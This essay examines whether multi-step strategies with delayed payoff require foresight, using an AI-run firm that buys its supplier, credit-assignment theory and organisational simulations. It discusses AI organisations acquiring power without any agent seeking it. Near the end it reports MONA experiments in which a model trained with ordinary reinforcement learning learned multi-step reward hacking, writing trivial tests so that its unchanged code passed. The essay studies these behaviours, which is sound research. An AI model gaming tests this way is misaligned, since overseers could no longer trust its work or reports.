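# Do multi-step strategies with delayed payoff require foresight? The argument from long-horizon credit assignment

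## A firm buys its supplier: the example and the terms

Some strategies bring losses at every step and a gain only at the end. According to the argument from long-horizon credit assignment, a firm, or any other system that learns from its results, is too unlikely to find such a strategy by trial and error with small changes. If it carries one out, something in the system must therefore model how the steps lead to the goal. The argument's name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule of behaviour from rewards. The horizon is the length of one run, from the first step to the final outcome. Credit assignment means working out which earlier steps brought about a result. Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961, according to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023).

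The argument is relevant to companies made of many AI agents. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) defines an AI organisation as a system of agents that have roles and cooperate towards common goals. The paper uses 12 software and consultancy tasks in which business goals conflict with safety guidelines, and it warns that intuitions about how a single agent makes ethical trade-offs may not apply to AI organisations.

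### The supplier example

Imagine a manufacturing firm in which AI agents run every department. The firm buys an important component from outside makers. In three years a shortage of that component will begin, and a firm that owns a component maker will keep producing while its rivals wait for parts. To be in that position, the firm has to get six decisions right, each with ten options.

| Decision | Agent in charge | The ten options | Effect when the firm takes the step |
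|---|---|---|---|
| Build a cash reserve | Finance | Ten shares of profit to hold back | Less money for current business |
| Choose the supplier | Purchasing | Ten component makers | Cost of the study, no income |
| Take it over | Acquisitions | Ten forms of deal, from a small stake to full purchase | The purchase price |
| Keep its staff | Personnel | Ten pay and contract packages | Higher wages |
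| Expand its plant | Engineering | Ten sizes of extension | Building costs and idle machines |
| Reserve its output | Sales | Ten shares of output to withhold from other customers | Lost sales |

To keep the example simple, we assume that exactly one option in each row works and that the firm gains only if it gets all six decisions right. If it gets five right but promises the extra output to a rival, it has an expensive subsidiary and no spare components when the shortage comes. The gain is a *delayed payoff* because it arrives only after several steps, each of which either costs money or brings nothing when the firm takes it.

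Firms often improve by *local search*, which means trying small changes to present behaviour and keeping those that improve results at once. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, an article on how organisations learn, describes much of the earlier modelling work in these terms. In the supplier example, local search already fails at the cash reserve. When the finance agent raises the share of profits it holds back from a twentieth to a tenth, the quarter's figures look worse, so it goes back to a twentieth. A sales agent that turns away outside customers sees revenue fall and takes them back. Every step in the table has a cost, shown in the last column, so local search undoes them all.

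Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004) illustrate the difference with two kinds of maze in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*. In a T-maze, an animal picks one of two branches and immediately learns whether it leads to food. In a labyrinth, each turn leads only to another junction. They point out that models of organisational learning had mostly dealt with the T-maze, where feedback may mislead but arrives after each choice.

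### Exploration and credit assignment

A firm that learns the supplier strategy from experience has to solve two problems. The first, *exploration*, is coming upon a successful sequence of steps for the first time. The firm has solved it once it has made the six right decisions, for whatever reason, and has components in stock when the shortage comes. The second problem, *credit assignment*, starts only then. The firm sees a large profit in the third year and has to work out which of the thousands of things its agents had done by then produced it. Many learning methods give most credit to whatever happened shortly before the reward, as Pignatelli and colleagues note. Such a method would give a price rise in the last month credit that belongs to a cash reserve from three years earlier.

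Pignatelli and colleagues use the example of a task in which an agent must pick up a key, later open a door with it, and only then find a reward. The agent has to explore until it happens to do both in one run. Credit assignment is then the process of working out from that run that the key mattered. The two are hard to separate in practice, because common algorithms often fail to learn from a few isolated successes. Pignatelli and colleagues consider it an open question how high the success rate must be before a given method starts to learn.

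A simulation by Denrell and colleagues shows the two problems at different points in the same process. An organisation has ten settings, each 0 or 1, so there are 1,024 possible states, and only one yields a payoff. In each period the organisation may change one setting or none, and it gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer. After each success it starts a new round from a random state but keeps what it has learned. Averaged over 1,000 simulated histories, the first success took more than 1,000 periods. By the hundredth round, organisations that passed credit back to earlier moves needed about 22 periods, compared with about 192 for those that reinforced only the final move, which produced the payoff.

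The large gain from credit assignment came entirely after the first success. During the first round, neither kind of organisation had any credit to pass back, so both wandered at random. In the simulation they could wander without penalty until they succeeded, whereas the firm in the supplier example pays for every wrong purchase and may run out of money.

The argument's usual name therefore conflates two claims. The first, that a firm will not find the supplier strategy by chance, is about exploration. The second, that a firm could not learn from a success even if it had one, is about credit assignment. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

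Nor is the rarity of rewards what makes credit hard to assign. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, show this by adding a fixed bonus to the reward at every step. Feedback now arrives constantly, yet the best policy is the same and learning it is no easier. What matters on their account is how much an action reveals about the eventual return:

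I(A; Z | S) = E[ D( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) ) ]

Here Z is the return, s the situation and a the action. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the returns shift when the action is known. E averages over the situations and actions that occur under the firm's current behaviour. At the start, almost every sequence of decisions in the supplier example ends without the shortage profit. Knowing which reserve the finance agent chose hardly changes the odds of that profit, so the quantity is close to zero. A quarterly bonus of the same size for every agent would not change that. The measure depends on what the firm already does, so a firm that almost never succeeds has little information for assigning credit, which is why people confuse the two problems.

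### Policies, value estimates and planners

A *policy* is a rule, learned or written, that maps a situation to an action. One policy for the acquisitions agent is "If a component maker with a full order book comes up for sale and the reserve exceeds the asking price, buy it." The rule contains no reason for the purchase and no mention of a shortage.

A *value estimate* is a learned number for how much final payoff tends to follow from a situation, with no record of the steps between. The acquisitions agent might have a score of 60 for "owns a component maker with its staff intact" and 5 for "owns a component maker whose engineers have left", and prefer whatever leads to the higher score. Denrell and colleagues use a standard rule for learning such numbers:

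Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Q(s, a) is the current estimated value of taking action a in situation s. R is any immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and a′ is the best known action there. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much the next situation's value counts toward it. A step that brings no immediate reward can therefore gain value by leading to a situation that already has value.

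The simulation used 0.2 for α, and 0.9 for γ when credit passed back. If the payoff is 100 and we ignore the costs of the steps, the first success gives the decision to reserve output a value of 20. On the next successful run, the plant expansion gains 0.2 × 0.9 × 20 = 3.6. Value moves back one decision per run, so the cash reserve has a value above zero only after the sixth success, which takes eighteen years if each run lasts three years and they happen one after another. A firm can instead pass credit back over many steps at once. When Denrell and colleagues credited the last thirty moves, performance improved quickly in the early rounds but levelled off at a worse level than with one-step credit, because the organisation had turned what was largely a random walk into a routine.

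They call the resulting table of numbers a "mental model", which is easy to confuse with a *world model*. A world model is information that can be used to predict what state of the world follows from each action. Machado, in lecture slides on reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. The supplier firm has one if it can predict, for instance, that in a year and a half a given extension will let the plant make 4,000 more units a month. The value of 3.6 for expanding the plant is not a prediction of this kind.

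A *planner* is a process that uses a world model to compare sequences of actions before the firm takes any of them. For example, a strategy agent is a planner if it tries thousands of the possible sequences on a simulated market and recommends the best one. The world model need not be detailed. *Looking forward and looking backward* (Gavetti and Levinthal, 2000) simulated firms whose models of their business had far fewer dimensions than the business itself, and found that even these crude models were a powerful guide to where to begin searching.

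This gives a planner an advantage in exploration. A value estimate for the cash reserve has to be learned from earlier successes, but a planner with a good enough world model can recommend the whole sequence to a firm that has never bought anything.

### What "foresight" might demand

In the strict sense, *foresight* is choosing a step because a model predicts that it leads, through later steps, to a goal. The firm has foresight in this sense only if it contains a planner. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a similar notion called agentic planning, in which a system uses a model of causes and effects to select actions that lead to outcomes it rates highly. It can be hard to tell whether a system does this. Carlsmith counts MuZero, which learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves, as a clear case. He leaves open the case of AlphaStar, which plays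 the strategy game StarCraft with flexible, long-term strategies but may or may not represent where they lead.

A weaker requirement is that the firm has a learned value estimate, a number that stands for future payoffs without describing the events that lead to them. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) argues from simulations of two animal experiments that such estimates alone can produce behaviour that looks planned. Apes and ravens chose a tool, waited for up to 17 hours, and could then use the tool to get food. Other researchers had taken the choice as a sign of flexible planning. Lind's model stores one number for the value of each response to an object and another for the value of the object itself, and updates both from what comes next. The model reproduced the main patterns in both experiments, and Lind cautiously concludes that this kind of learning cannot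 be ruled out as the full explanation. However, the animals had already earned food with the right tools in training, so they did not have to discover the tools' value through their own exploration.

The weakest requirement is a policy shaped by past results, with no representation of the future. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* describes how reinforcement can leave an organisation with routines that guide its choices without calculating long-term consequences. Competition between firms can also shape a policy. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a forum post, contrasts organisations that promote and dismiss members according to their performance with consumers who choose between whole corporations, causing the ineffective ones to close. A firm might keep the staff of every company it buys simply because firms with a different habit went out of business.

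Whether delayed payoffs require foresight depends on which of these meanings of "foresight" we use. If a policy with the right history counts, the claim is close to trivial, since any firm that reliably carries out the six steps has something that makes it do so. The claim is strong if only a planner counts, and anyone defending it then has to show that neither value estimates nor inherited habits could produce the same steps.

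### The argument in premises

Applied to the supplier, the argument runs as follows.

1. The strategy pays only if the firm gets all six decisions right, and until then each step brings a cost or nothing.
2. Local search keeps only changes that improve results at once, so it drops every one of the steps.
3. Chance is too unlikely to produce the whole sequence, one in a million, within the number of attempts a firm can afford.
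4. Apart from local search and chance, a firm can arrive at the strategy only if something in it links the steps to the goal.
5. So if the firm carries out the strategy, something in it links the steps to the goal.
6. Only a component that represents the whole goal can supply that link.
7. So one component of the firm represents the whole goal.

The word "link" in premise 4 is as ambiguous as "foresight", so a defender of the argument has to say whether a value estimate counts as a link. The first five lines do not support premise 6, because the link might be spread across the finance agent, the acquisitions agent and the others, with no single agent having all of it. Carlsmith explicitly leaves open the possibility that a planner could consist of many interacting parts that do not plan.

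*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a small example of a system with a goal that its parts lack. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the actor picks actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic predicts rewards as accurately as it can. Neither maximises the reward, but the pair behaves as a single agent that does. The example has only one decision, so it doesn't address delayed payoffs.

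If the argument succeeds through line 7, a company of AI agents cannot seek power in new ways unless some component represents that aim, and an inspector who examined every component could in principle find it. If the argument fails, the company could gather cash, suppliers and control over scarce parts even though no agent in it seeks power. That would be an example of what Jørgensen and colleagues regard as a key safety challenge, in which simpler agents inadvertently form a collective agent with its own goals.

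Critics have two main replies. In the first, they challenge premises 3 and 4 by pointing to end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system, or all the agents in it, using only the final outcome. In the second, they deny premise 1 by arguing that a strategy can be built in small steps with *intermediate payoffs*, which are gains from a partial strategy that are large enough for local search to keep that part.

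## The case that foresight is required

### A process that can neither wait nor take a detour

Natural selection is a clear case of local search. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979, revised 1984), describes it as a "locally maximizing machine" and contrasts it with humans, who can accept a loss today because of what it makes possible. Elster used this contrast to argue that biology and the social sciences need different kinds of explanation, but it also explains why local search would miss the supplier strategy.

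The machine's inputs are mutations. Elster assumes that they are small, typically a change of one letter in the genetic code, and that they arise regardless of what the organism needs. If the first organism with a mutation has more offspring as a result, the mutation spreads through the population. Otherwise it disappears. Each mutation that spreads changes the organism, and therefore which further mutations would help. Once no possible mutation would help, the population is at a local maximum and stays there.

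Such a process cannot *wait*, which means refusing a gain now for the sake of a larger one later. Elster imagines three forms of a protein, A, B and C. B works better than A, and C works better than B, but single mutations lead only from A to B and from A to C. If B comes first, it spreads, and C is then out of reach. The process also cannot use an *indirect strategy*, which means accepting a loss now for the sake of a gain later. If B is instead worse than A, and C is better than A but reachable only through B, organisms with B leave fewer descendants and the population never reaches C.

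The supplier strategy is indirect. A is the firm now, B is the firm after paying for a component maker it does not yet need, and C is the firm that keeps producing during the shortage. The firm may also have to wait. Suppose an outside maker offers a discount to customers who sign an exclusive ten-year contract. A firm using local search would accept because its costs would fall this quarter, but the contract would then prevent it from using components of its own. Elster's examples from human life are investment, which is indirect, and the patent system, which is a form of waiting because it slows the spread of each invention in order to increase the number of inventions.

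Elster grants some exceptions. When an organism acquires a second copy of a gene, the copy can mutate into a useless form and later into one that may be better than the original. A structure that evolved for one purpose also has other properties, which can become valuable when the environment changes. Biologists call this preadaptation, and it can bring a population to a form it could not have reached in a constant environment. A firm that bought a component maker for its land would be in a similar position when the shortage began. Elster regards preadaptation as a matter of chance, without the generality of natural selection. He also leaves out genetic drift, the random spread of mutations that bring no benefit.

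Because of these exceptions, Elster makes a claim about the burden of proof. He holds that we may presume a feature of an organism is better than its close variants until someone shows otherwise, but not that it is the best of all possible variants. For human choice he reverses the presumption, so a failure to find the best option needs a special explanation. By this reasoning, a firm's successful supplier strategy is good evidence of foresight until someone demonstrates another route to it. Premise 4 of the argument is the stronger claim that there is no other route.

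Selection among firms might explain the supplier strategy. Elster replies that societies have no general mechanism corresponding to natural selection, so a practice's useful effects do not by themselves explain why it persists. *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000) calls this the empty black box problem, meaning that most such explanations in social science have no obvious mechanism behind them. To explain the strategy by competition, one would have to show that earlier shortages closed the firms that owned no supplier, and that the survivors kept the habit of buying one. That may be true in some industries, but it needs evidence in each case.

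Elster thinks foresight can arise without earlier foresight, because natural selection produced the human capacity to find global maxima. He explains a particular plan as the use of a general problem-solving capacity, which local search produced. The same could happen in a firm. An agent that predicts next week's deliveries saves money next week, and one that predicts next month's saves more. After many small improvements, each of which saves money immediately, the firm may have a forecasting agent that can compare takeovers, even though the firm has never made money from a takeover.

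On this two-step account, a defender of the argument has to claim only that the firm has foresight when it carries out the strategy, however it acquired that foresight. A training process that responds only to the latest result may still produce a planner.

### One attempt in a million

A defender also has to rule out luck. Suppose that each of the six agents picks one of its ten options at random, independently of the others. The chance that all six are right is

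(1/10)⁶ = 1/1,000,000

and the average number of attempts needed for a first success is the inverse, one million. Now suppose that 1,000 firms each make an attempt every three years, with staggered starts, so that about 333 attempts end each year. The first success takes about 3,000 years on average. In thirty years the firms make 10,000 attempts, and the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1%. Keeping records doesn't help much. If all the firms shared a list of failed combinations and never repeated one, the average would fall only by half.

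Firms that learn from their quarterly results do even worse. Each right option costs money, so the agents learn to stay with present practice. Suppose each agent does so nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random from the ten options. If present practice is wrong at every decision, each agent has a one in a hundred chance of picking the right option, and the whole sequence has a one in a trillion chance. The same 1,000 firms would need about three billion years to find it.

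These figures depend heavily on how many options work. If *k* of *m* options work at each of *n* decisions, and working options can be combined freely, the average number of attempts is (*m*/*k*)ⁿ.

| Working options at each decision | Successful combinations per million | Average attempts | Average time for 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 years |
| 2 in 10 | 64 | 15,625 | 47 years |
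| 3 in 10 | 729 | about 1,370 | about 4 years |
| 5 in 10 | 15,625 | 64 | about 10 weeks |

With three working options at each decision, an industry could arrive at the strategy within a few years without anyone having thought of it. Many business decisions are probably this forgiving, since a firm that holds back slightly too much cash can usually still buy its supplier. But success by luck becomes unlikely again when the strategy is longer. With three working options at each of twelve decisions, it takes about 1.9 million attempts on average. The argument therefore applies better to long strategies that leave little room for error than to long strategies in general.

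The calculation also assumes that the six choices are independent. Suppose a firm has a one-in-ten chance of setting the right cash reserve, but firms that do so also tend to get the other choices right, perhaps because all their departments follow the same handbook. If each of the other five choices is then right half the time, the average falls to 320 attempts, which 1,000 firms would make in about a year. Dependence between firms lengthens the wait. If all of them copy the same consultant, they make only one distinct attempt every three years, and the average wait rises to three million years.

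Agents also have prior knowledge. An acquisitions agent that has read about firms that bought their suppliers does not choose at random, because it can copy a strategy that someone else discovered, whether through foresight or luck. The calculation therefore applies only to strategies that are new to everyone the agent could imitate.

Finally, the firm gets no sign when only some of its decisions are right. Denrell and colleagues illustrate the effect with Herbert Simon's example of a safe that has ten dials with a hundred settings each, or 100¹⁰ combinations. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief can work on one dial at a time and needs only about 500 trials. In the supplier example, a signal after each right decision would cut the search from a million attempts to an average of 33, if the firm never repeats a failed option. If the only signal were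 a gain after the first three right decisions, and the firm kept those decisions, it would need about 1,000 attempts for each half, or 2,000 in all.

A click gives information, which need not come as money. Elster notes in passing that engineers can learn from failures and evolution cannot. A firm that gets five of six decisions right could learn a great deal from its failure if it could work out which decision was wrong. But local search scores this failure the same as getting all six wrong, or lower, because it cost more.

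### The chain task

Reinforcement learning has a standard task with the same structure. An agent starts at one end of a row of positions, and the only reward is at the other end. At each position, one action moves it a step forward and another sends it back to the start. If the agent needs *N* correct actions in succession and chooses between the two at random, an attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)ᴺ, so reaching the reward takes 2ᴺ attempts on average. That is about a thousand attempts for ten steps, a million for twenty and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. Because the number grows exponentially with the length of the chain, extra firms or faster attempts soon stop helping.

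This result holds for undirected exploration, in which an agent departs from its preferred action at random. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) explains why such methods are so inefficient. An agent that stores only an average value for each action cannot distinguish an untried action from one it has tried many times and found to be poor, so it wastes attempts on actions it could already rule out.

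Their own method also tracks two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from having little data about an action. The other comes from the spread of final results, which in a predictable environment reflects the agent's own varied behaviour. The method passes uncertainty back from each situation to the one before, much as the rule in the supplier example passes back value. An early step then becomes attractive if it leads to a part of the task where the results are still uncertain. Moerland and colleagues report that both kinds of uncertainty can greatly improve learning where exploration is hard, and they stress that the method uses no forward planning or model of the environment.

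The exponential figure therefore does not prove that long chains require a planner. An agent fails at most twenty times on a twenty-step chain if it tries each action once at each position and can return to the furthest position it has reached.

The supplier example is harder because its errors stay hidden. In the chain task, a wrong action returns the agent to the start, so it can see the mistake at once, but in the firm, a wrong pay package may look just like the right one until the shortage begins. Six decisions with ten options each lead to a million different end positions, all unfamiliar, and an agent that seeks out unfamiliar positions may have to visit most of them. The argument works against directed exploration only if the reward comes late and the firm cannot recognise a mistake before then. Real firms often can recognise one earlier, for example when the engineers of a newly bought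 supplier start to resign.

### Simulated organisations

The simulation by Denrell and colleagues supports the claim about chance, because wandering at random until the first success was no quicker than checking all 1,024 states one by one. If a real firm took three months to change each setting, the search would take over 250 years.

The results after the first success are less favourable to the argument. In a further test, Denrell and colleagues let organisations learn for 99 rounds, then started the last round with a chosen number of settings different from the rewarded combination. With all ten settings wrong, organisations that passed credit back needed 32 periods on average, while the others needed nearly 200. Organisations that did not pass credit back had learned to value only the states one change away from success, so even two changes away they searched mostly at random.

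In the organisations that passed credit back, 92% of the moves based on learned values led closer to the goal. These organisations had no planner, and each agent took the action with the highest learned value. An observer who saw only these moves might well conclude that the organisation was carrying out a plan.

The organisations had to face the same problem repeatedly to learn those numbers, whereas the supplier firm faces its shortage once. The rewarded combination also never changed, and there were no opponents. Denrell and colleagues left out immediate payoffs, so their organisations never had to accept worse results in the short run. They think passing credit back might help organisations get through such dips in performance, but they did not test this.

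Denrell and colleagues also simulated staff turnover by resetting some agents' learned values to zero. When credit passed back one step at a time, any turnover worsened performance, most of all when it affected agents responsible for states close to the goal. A planner could work out the route again for a newcomer. If a firm carries out a long strategy successfully while it keeps replacing its agents, that is some evidence for a planner, although written procedures could have the same effect.

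Fang and Levinthal (2009), in *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, find that exploitation (acting on what currently looks best) can be the worse choice in problems with several stages, because an organisation's representation may capture only part of the problem. A firm with a few correct values may therefore do better if it does not follow them too strictly.

Gavetti and Levinthal compared learning from experience with looking ahead by simulating organisations. They used the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman developed for biology. N is the number of policy choices an organisation makes, and K is the number of other choices that affect each choice's payoff. When K is high, the landscape of payoffs has many peaks, and an organisation that changes one choice at a time tends to get stuck on a low one. Some of the simulated organisations searched this way, while others used a simplified map of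 the landscape to judge broad types of strategy before trying any.

When Gavetti and Levinthal added selection between organisations, those with a map tended to dominate. Organisations that switched to a different map did much worse than those that kept theirs, so looking ahead also had risks. Gavetti and Levinthal conclude that the two kinds of search are largely complementary, because organisations can use the map to set a direction and experience to fill in the details.

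In the supplier example, a crude map that got three of the six decisions right and left the other three open would cut the number of combinations from a million to 1,000. This supports the claim that foresight greatly helps exploration. It does not show that foresight is necessary, because the simulation gave organisations their maps at the outset and left out the effort of acquiring them. Every combination in the NK model also has some payoff, so the organisations that learned from experience always had something to learn from, unlike the supplier firm.

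The simulation also does not show that any one member of a firm has to hold the map, because Gavetti and Levinthal gave each map to an organisation as a whole. Csaszar (2015) instead defines a mental representation as a model of reality in the mind of an individual, which fits a chief executive who thinks through a takeover.

### Planning as a precondition of power-seeking

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI reaches a similar requirement without a calculation about chance. He limits his argument to systems that have advanced capabilities, engage in agentic planning, and have "strategic awareness". A system is strategically aware if it plans with models that give a reasonably accurate representation of the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

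He makes planning a precondition because he expects AI systems to seek power as a means to other goals. Money, computing resources and freedom from interference are useful for many different goals, so a system may seek them even if nobody gave it power as a goal. To choose something as a means, a system needs information about what it leads to and has to act on that information. In the supplier firm, a strategy agent might predict that control over scarce components will make rivals dependent on the firm, and recommend the takeover for that reason. If none of the firm's agents made such predictions, the firm could not seek power in this sense.

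This is partly a matter of definition. A firm that buys component makers out of habit may end up with the only working supply in a shortage. Its rivals then depend on it as much as if it had planned this. The firm has gained power without seeking it, and Carlsmith's precondition does not rule this out. Showing that it is unlikely requires the earlier calculation and its assumptions about how many options work and whether the firm can see its mistakes.

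Foresight makes a practical difference when a firm meets a new obstacle. Suppose a competition authority blocks a takeover meant to secure components before a shortage. A firm that plans ahead can compare a minority stake, a long-term contract and a new factory, and choose the one that still secures the components in time. Without foresight, the firm has only the responses it has already learned. If none of them fits, it has to search again by trial and error, with the shortage closer and less money in reserve.

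## The reply from end-to-end training

In the supplier example, the agents have so far judged each step by the next quarter's figures. End-to-end training instead treats a whole run, from the cash reserve to the shortage three years later, as one trial and adjusts all six agents based only on the final profit. None of the agents has to predict the shortage, because a successful run makes every decision in it more likely in the next run, including early decisions that lost money.

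If this reply is right, premise 4 is false, and nothing in the firm has to link the steps to the goal. The training process links them by comparing what the agents did with how the run ended, and that process need not be part of the firm. A developer could train the six agents elsewhere and sell them to a manufacturer. The finance agent would then build up a cash reserve without any model of what the cash is for.

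### Crediting every step of a successful run

A *policy-gradient* method changes the probabilities with which an agent picks its options, in the direction that raises the expected final result. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, a paper on training language-model agents, give the standard formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the expected final reward, θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action aₜ in situation sₜ. The term ∇ log π is the change in θ that makes the action more probable. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than usual. If training uses one final score for the whole run, A is the same at every step, so training makes every step of a successful run more probable.

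To apply this to the six decisions, suppose each agent starts with equal probabilities for its ten options. A successful run scores 1 and a failed run scores 0, and we ignore the penalties for the steps for now. Each agent keeps a number for every option, and the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to that number. A failed run leaves the numbers unchanged. With a step size of 1, a successful run raises the number for the chosen option by 1 minus its current probability and lowers the number for each other option by that option's current probability.

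| Successes so far | Chance that one agent picks the right option | Chance that all six do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 23% | 1 in 6,400 |
| 2 | 41% | 1 in 196 |
| 3 | 58% | 1 in 27 |
| 4 | 69% | 1 in 10 |

On average, over 99% of the runs needed to get four successes come before the first success. After that, learning is fast, and the finance agent learns as quickly as the sales agent, even though its decision came years earlier.

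The method also strengthens decisions that had nothing to do with the success. If the firm repainted its offices during the run, repainting becomes more likely. This error averages out over many successes, because successful runs without repainting push the probability back down. One or two successes are too few to correct it, and a real firm makes thousands of irrelevant decisions in three years.

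The cost of the steps is a more serious problem. If the payoff is 100 and the purchase costs 5, the purchase improves the average result only if the other five decisions are right in more than 5% of runs. If the other five agents choose independently and are equally reliable, each has to be right about 55% of the time. While they choose at random, the average update makes the purchase less likely. One lucky success makes it more likely, but raises each agent's chance of choosing correctly only to 23%, and every failed purchase in the thousands of runs before the next success makes the purchase less likely again.

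End-to-end training is therefore less able to find strategies with delayed payoff than it first appears. Local search keeps a step if it helps immediately, while training on final results keeps a step if it helps by the end of the run, given what the rest of the firm usually does. If a step is useful only in combination with five others, neither method keeps it until most of the others are in place.

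### Passing value back one decision at a time

Denrell and colleagues used a form of *temporal-difference learning* that passes value back one decision at a time. In the supplier example, value first reaches the cash reserve on the sixth success.

Very little of it arrives. With the same settings as before (a learning rate of 0.2, a discount of 0.9 and a payoff of 100), the value of the cash reserve after the sixth success is

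0.2⁶ × 0.9⁵ × 100 ≈ 0.004

It would eventually settle at 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59. It would get halfway there after about 28 successes, which would take 84 years with three-year runs done one after another.

The firm can avoid most of this delay by storing the record of its first success and learning from it repeatedly. If it works backwards through the record from the last decision, the cash reserve gains some value in a single pass, and about two dozen passes bring that value to half its final level. This takes computing time instead of years. The slow movement of value is therefore a weak objection to the reply, provided the firm has a success on record and the next shortage resembles the last.

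Temporal-difference learning also has an advantage over crediting whole runs, because it attaches value to situations. Owning a component maker with its staff intact has the same value however the firm came to own it. If some firms have bought suppliers for unrelated reasons and later profited from a shortage, the acquisitions agent can learn from their records that this situation is valuable. Reaching it then gives the agent a learning signal long before the next shortage.

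Neither method requires the firm to predict a sequence of events. The agents end up with higher probabilities or values for the right options, and none of those numbers represents a shortage. If "foresight" means having a planner, both methods are counterexamples to premise 4.

### What delay and noise cost

Many training methods count later rewards for less. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, give the usual formula for the return that follows an action at time t:

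Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount γ is between 0 and 1, so the weight of a reward shrinks with its distance from the action, whether or not the action had anything to do with it. With a discount of 0.99 per day, a payoff five years away has a weight of

0.99¹⁸²⁵ ≈ 0.00000001

or about one hundred-millionth. A profit of $100 million would count for about one dollar in the update for a decision made five years earlier, and any cost above that would outweigh it. Over the three years of the supplier example, the weight is about one sixty-thousandth.

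The designer of a training process can avoid this by choosing a different discount. If the firm discounts by 0.99 per decision instead of per day, the cash reserve keeps 95% of the credit. Wang and colleagues use no discount in their description of long tasks for language-model agents. Without a discount, the credit for each step is noisier, because everything that happens later in the run affects it at full strength.

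We can estimate how much data the noise demands. Suppose the purchase adds 2% to a firm's profit and other causes make profits vary with a standard deviation of 20%. An analyst compares firms that made the purchase with firms that did not, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The number of firms needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 2)² ≈ 1,570

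The analyst therefore needs about 3,140 firms in all, more than most industries contain. If the effect were 1%, the analyst would need four times as many. The calculation also assumes that acquiring firms are chosen at random. In practice, firms that can afford a takeover were probably more profitable to begin with, which would make the purchase look better than it is.

An average effect of 2% can hide a much larger effect in a few firms. If the complete strategy raised profit by 64% and one firm in 32 had the other five decisions right, the purchase would raise profit by 64% in those firms and by 2% on average. A handful of those firms would be enough to detect the effect. Credit for a single step is therefore hard to establish until the rest of the strategy is in place.

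### When final results carry enough information

The flat start in the table is an instance of a general result that Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2021). In a version of the chain task with length H, if a policy picks the forward action less than a quarter of the time at each position, the gradient is at most (1/3) to the power H/4. At a hundred steps that is about one trillionth. The gradient is almost zero, as it would be for the best policy, even though this policy is far from the best. The bound also applies to many of the higher derivatives, so using the curvature of the reward as well as its slope helps little.

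In the supplier example, the exact gradient for the right option at any one decision starts at 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, because it is proportional to the chance that the whole run succeeds. Agarwal and co-authors obtain much better guarantees when training runs begin from a wide range of situations. For instance, a developer with a simulator could start some runs with a firm that already owns an expanded component maker and only has to reserve the maker's output.

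*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) contains a result that favours the reply. It compares a learner that sees only the total reward of each run with one that sees a reward for each step. The paper proves that the first learner needs more data by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes coverage, meaning that the data contain the situations and actions of a good policy often enough. These can be scattered over different runs, so no single run has to contain the whole strategy.

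How much this helps depends on what counts as a situation. If firms can reach "owns a component maker with its staff intact" by many routes, ordinary business records may cover it well. In the strict version of the supplier example, however, one wrong choice makes the whole strategy fail, so the situation before the last decision has to include all five earlier choices. If agents choose at random, the right final decision in that situation turns up in one run in a million, which is as rare as success.

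The comparison also concerns learners that work from a given set of data. When a firm collects its own data, feedback after each step has the further benefit of helping it decide where to search next. The theorem therefore supports the reply on credit assignment but does not resolve the problem of exploration.

### Cutting the reward off at each step

If passing reward back is what makes delayed strategies learnable, blocking it should prevent agents from learning them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in the experiments they report in *MONA*. They wanted to stop AI agents from learning harmful strategies that their overseers cannot recognise, and they focused on what they call multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and doing so requires at least two steps, none of which is enough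 alone. The supplier strategy has the same structure, with six steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected after it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the model to choose each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In the two experiments with language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first step.

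In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The test score depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The code score depended on how many of the model's own tests the code passed, with a penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues had instructed the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

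After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged, while the MONA model's code sorted the list. The ordinary model earned higher scores in training than the MONA model but did worse on independent tests. Easy tests raise the reward only in the next step, so the ordinary model had learned a two-step strategy from results.

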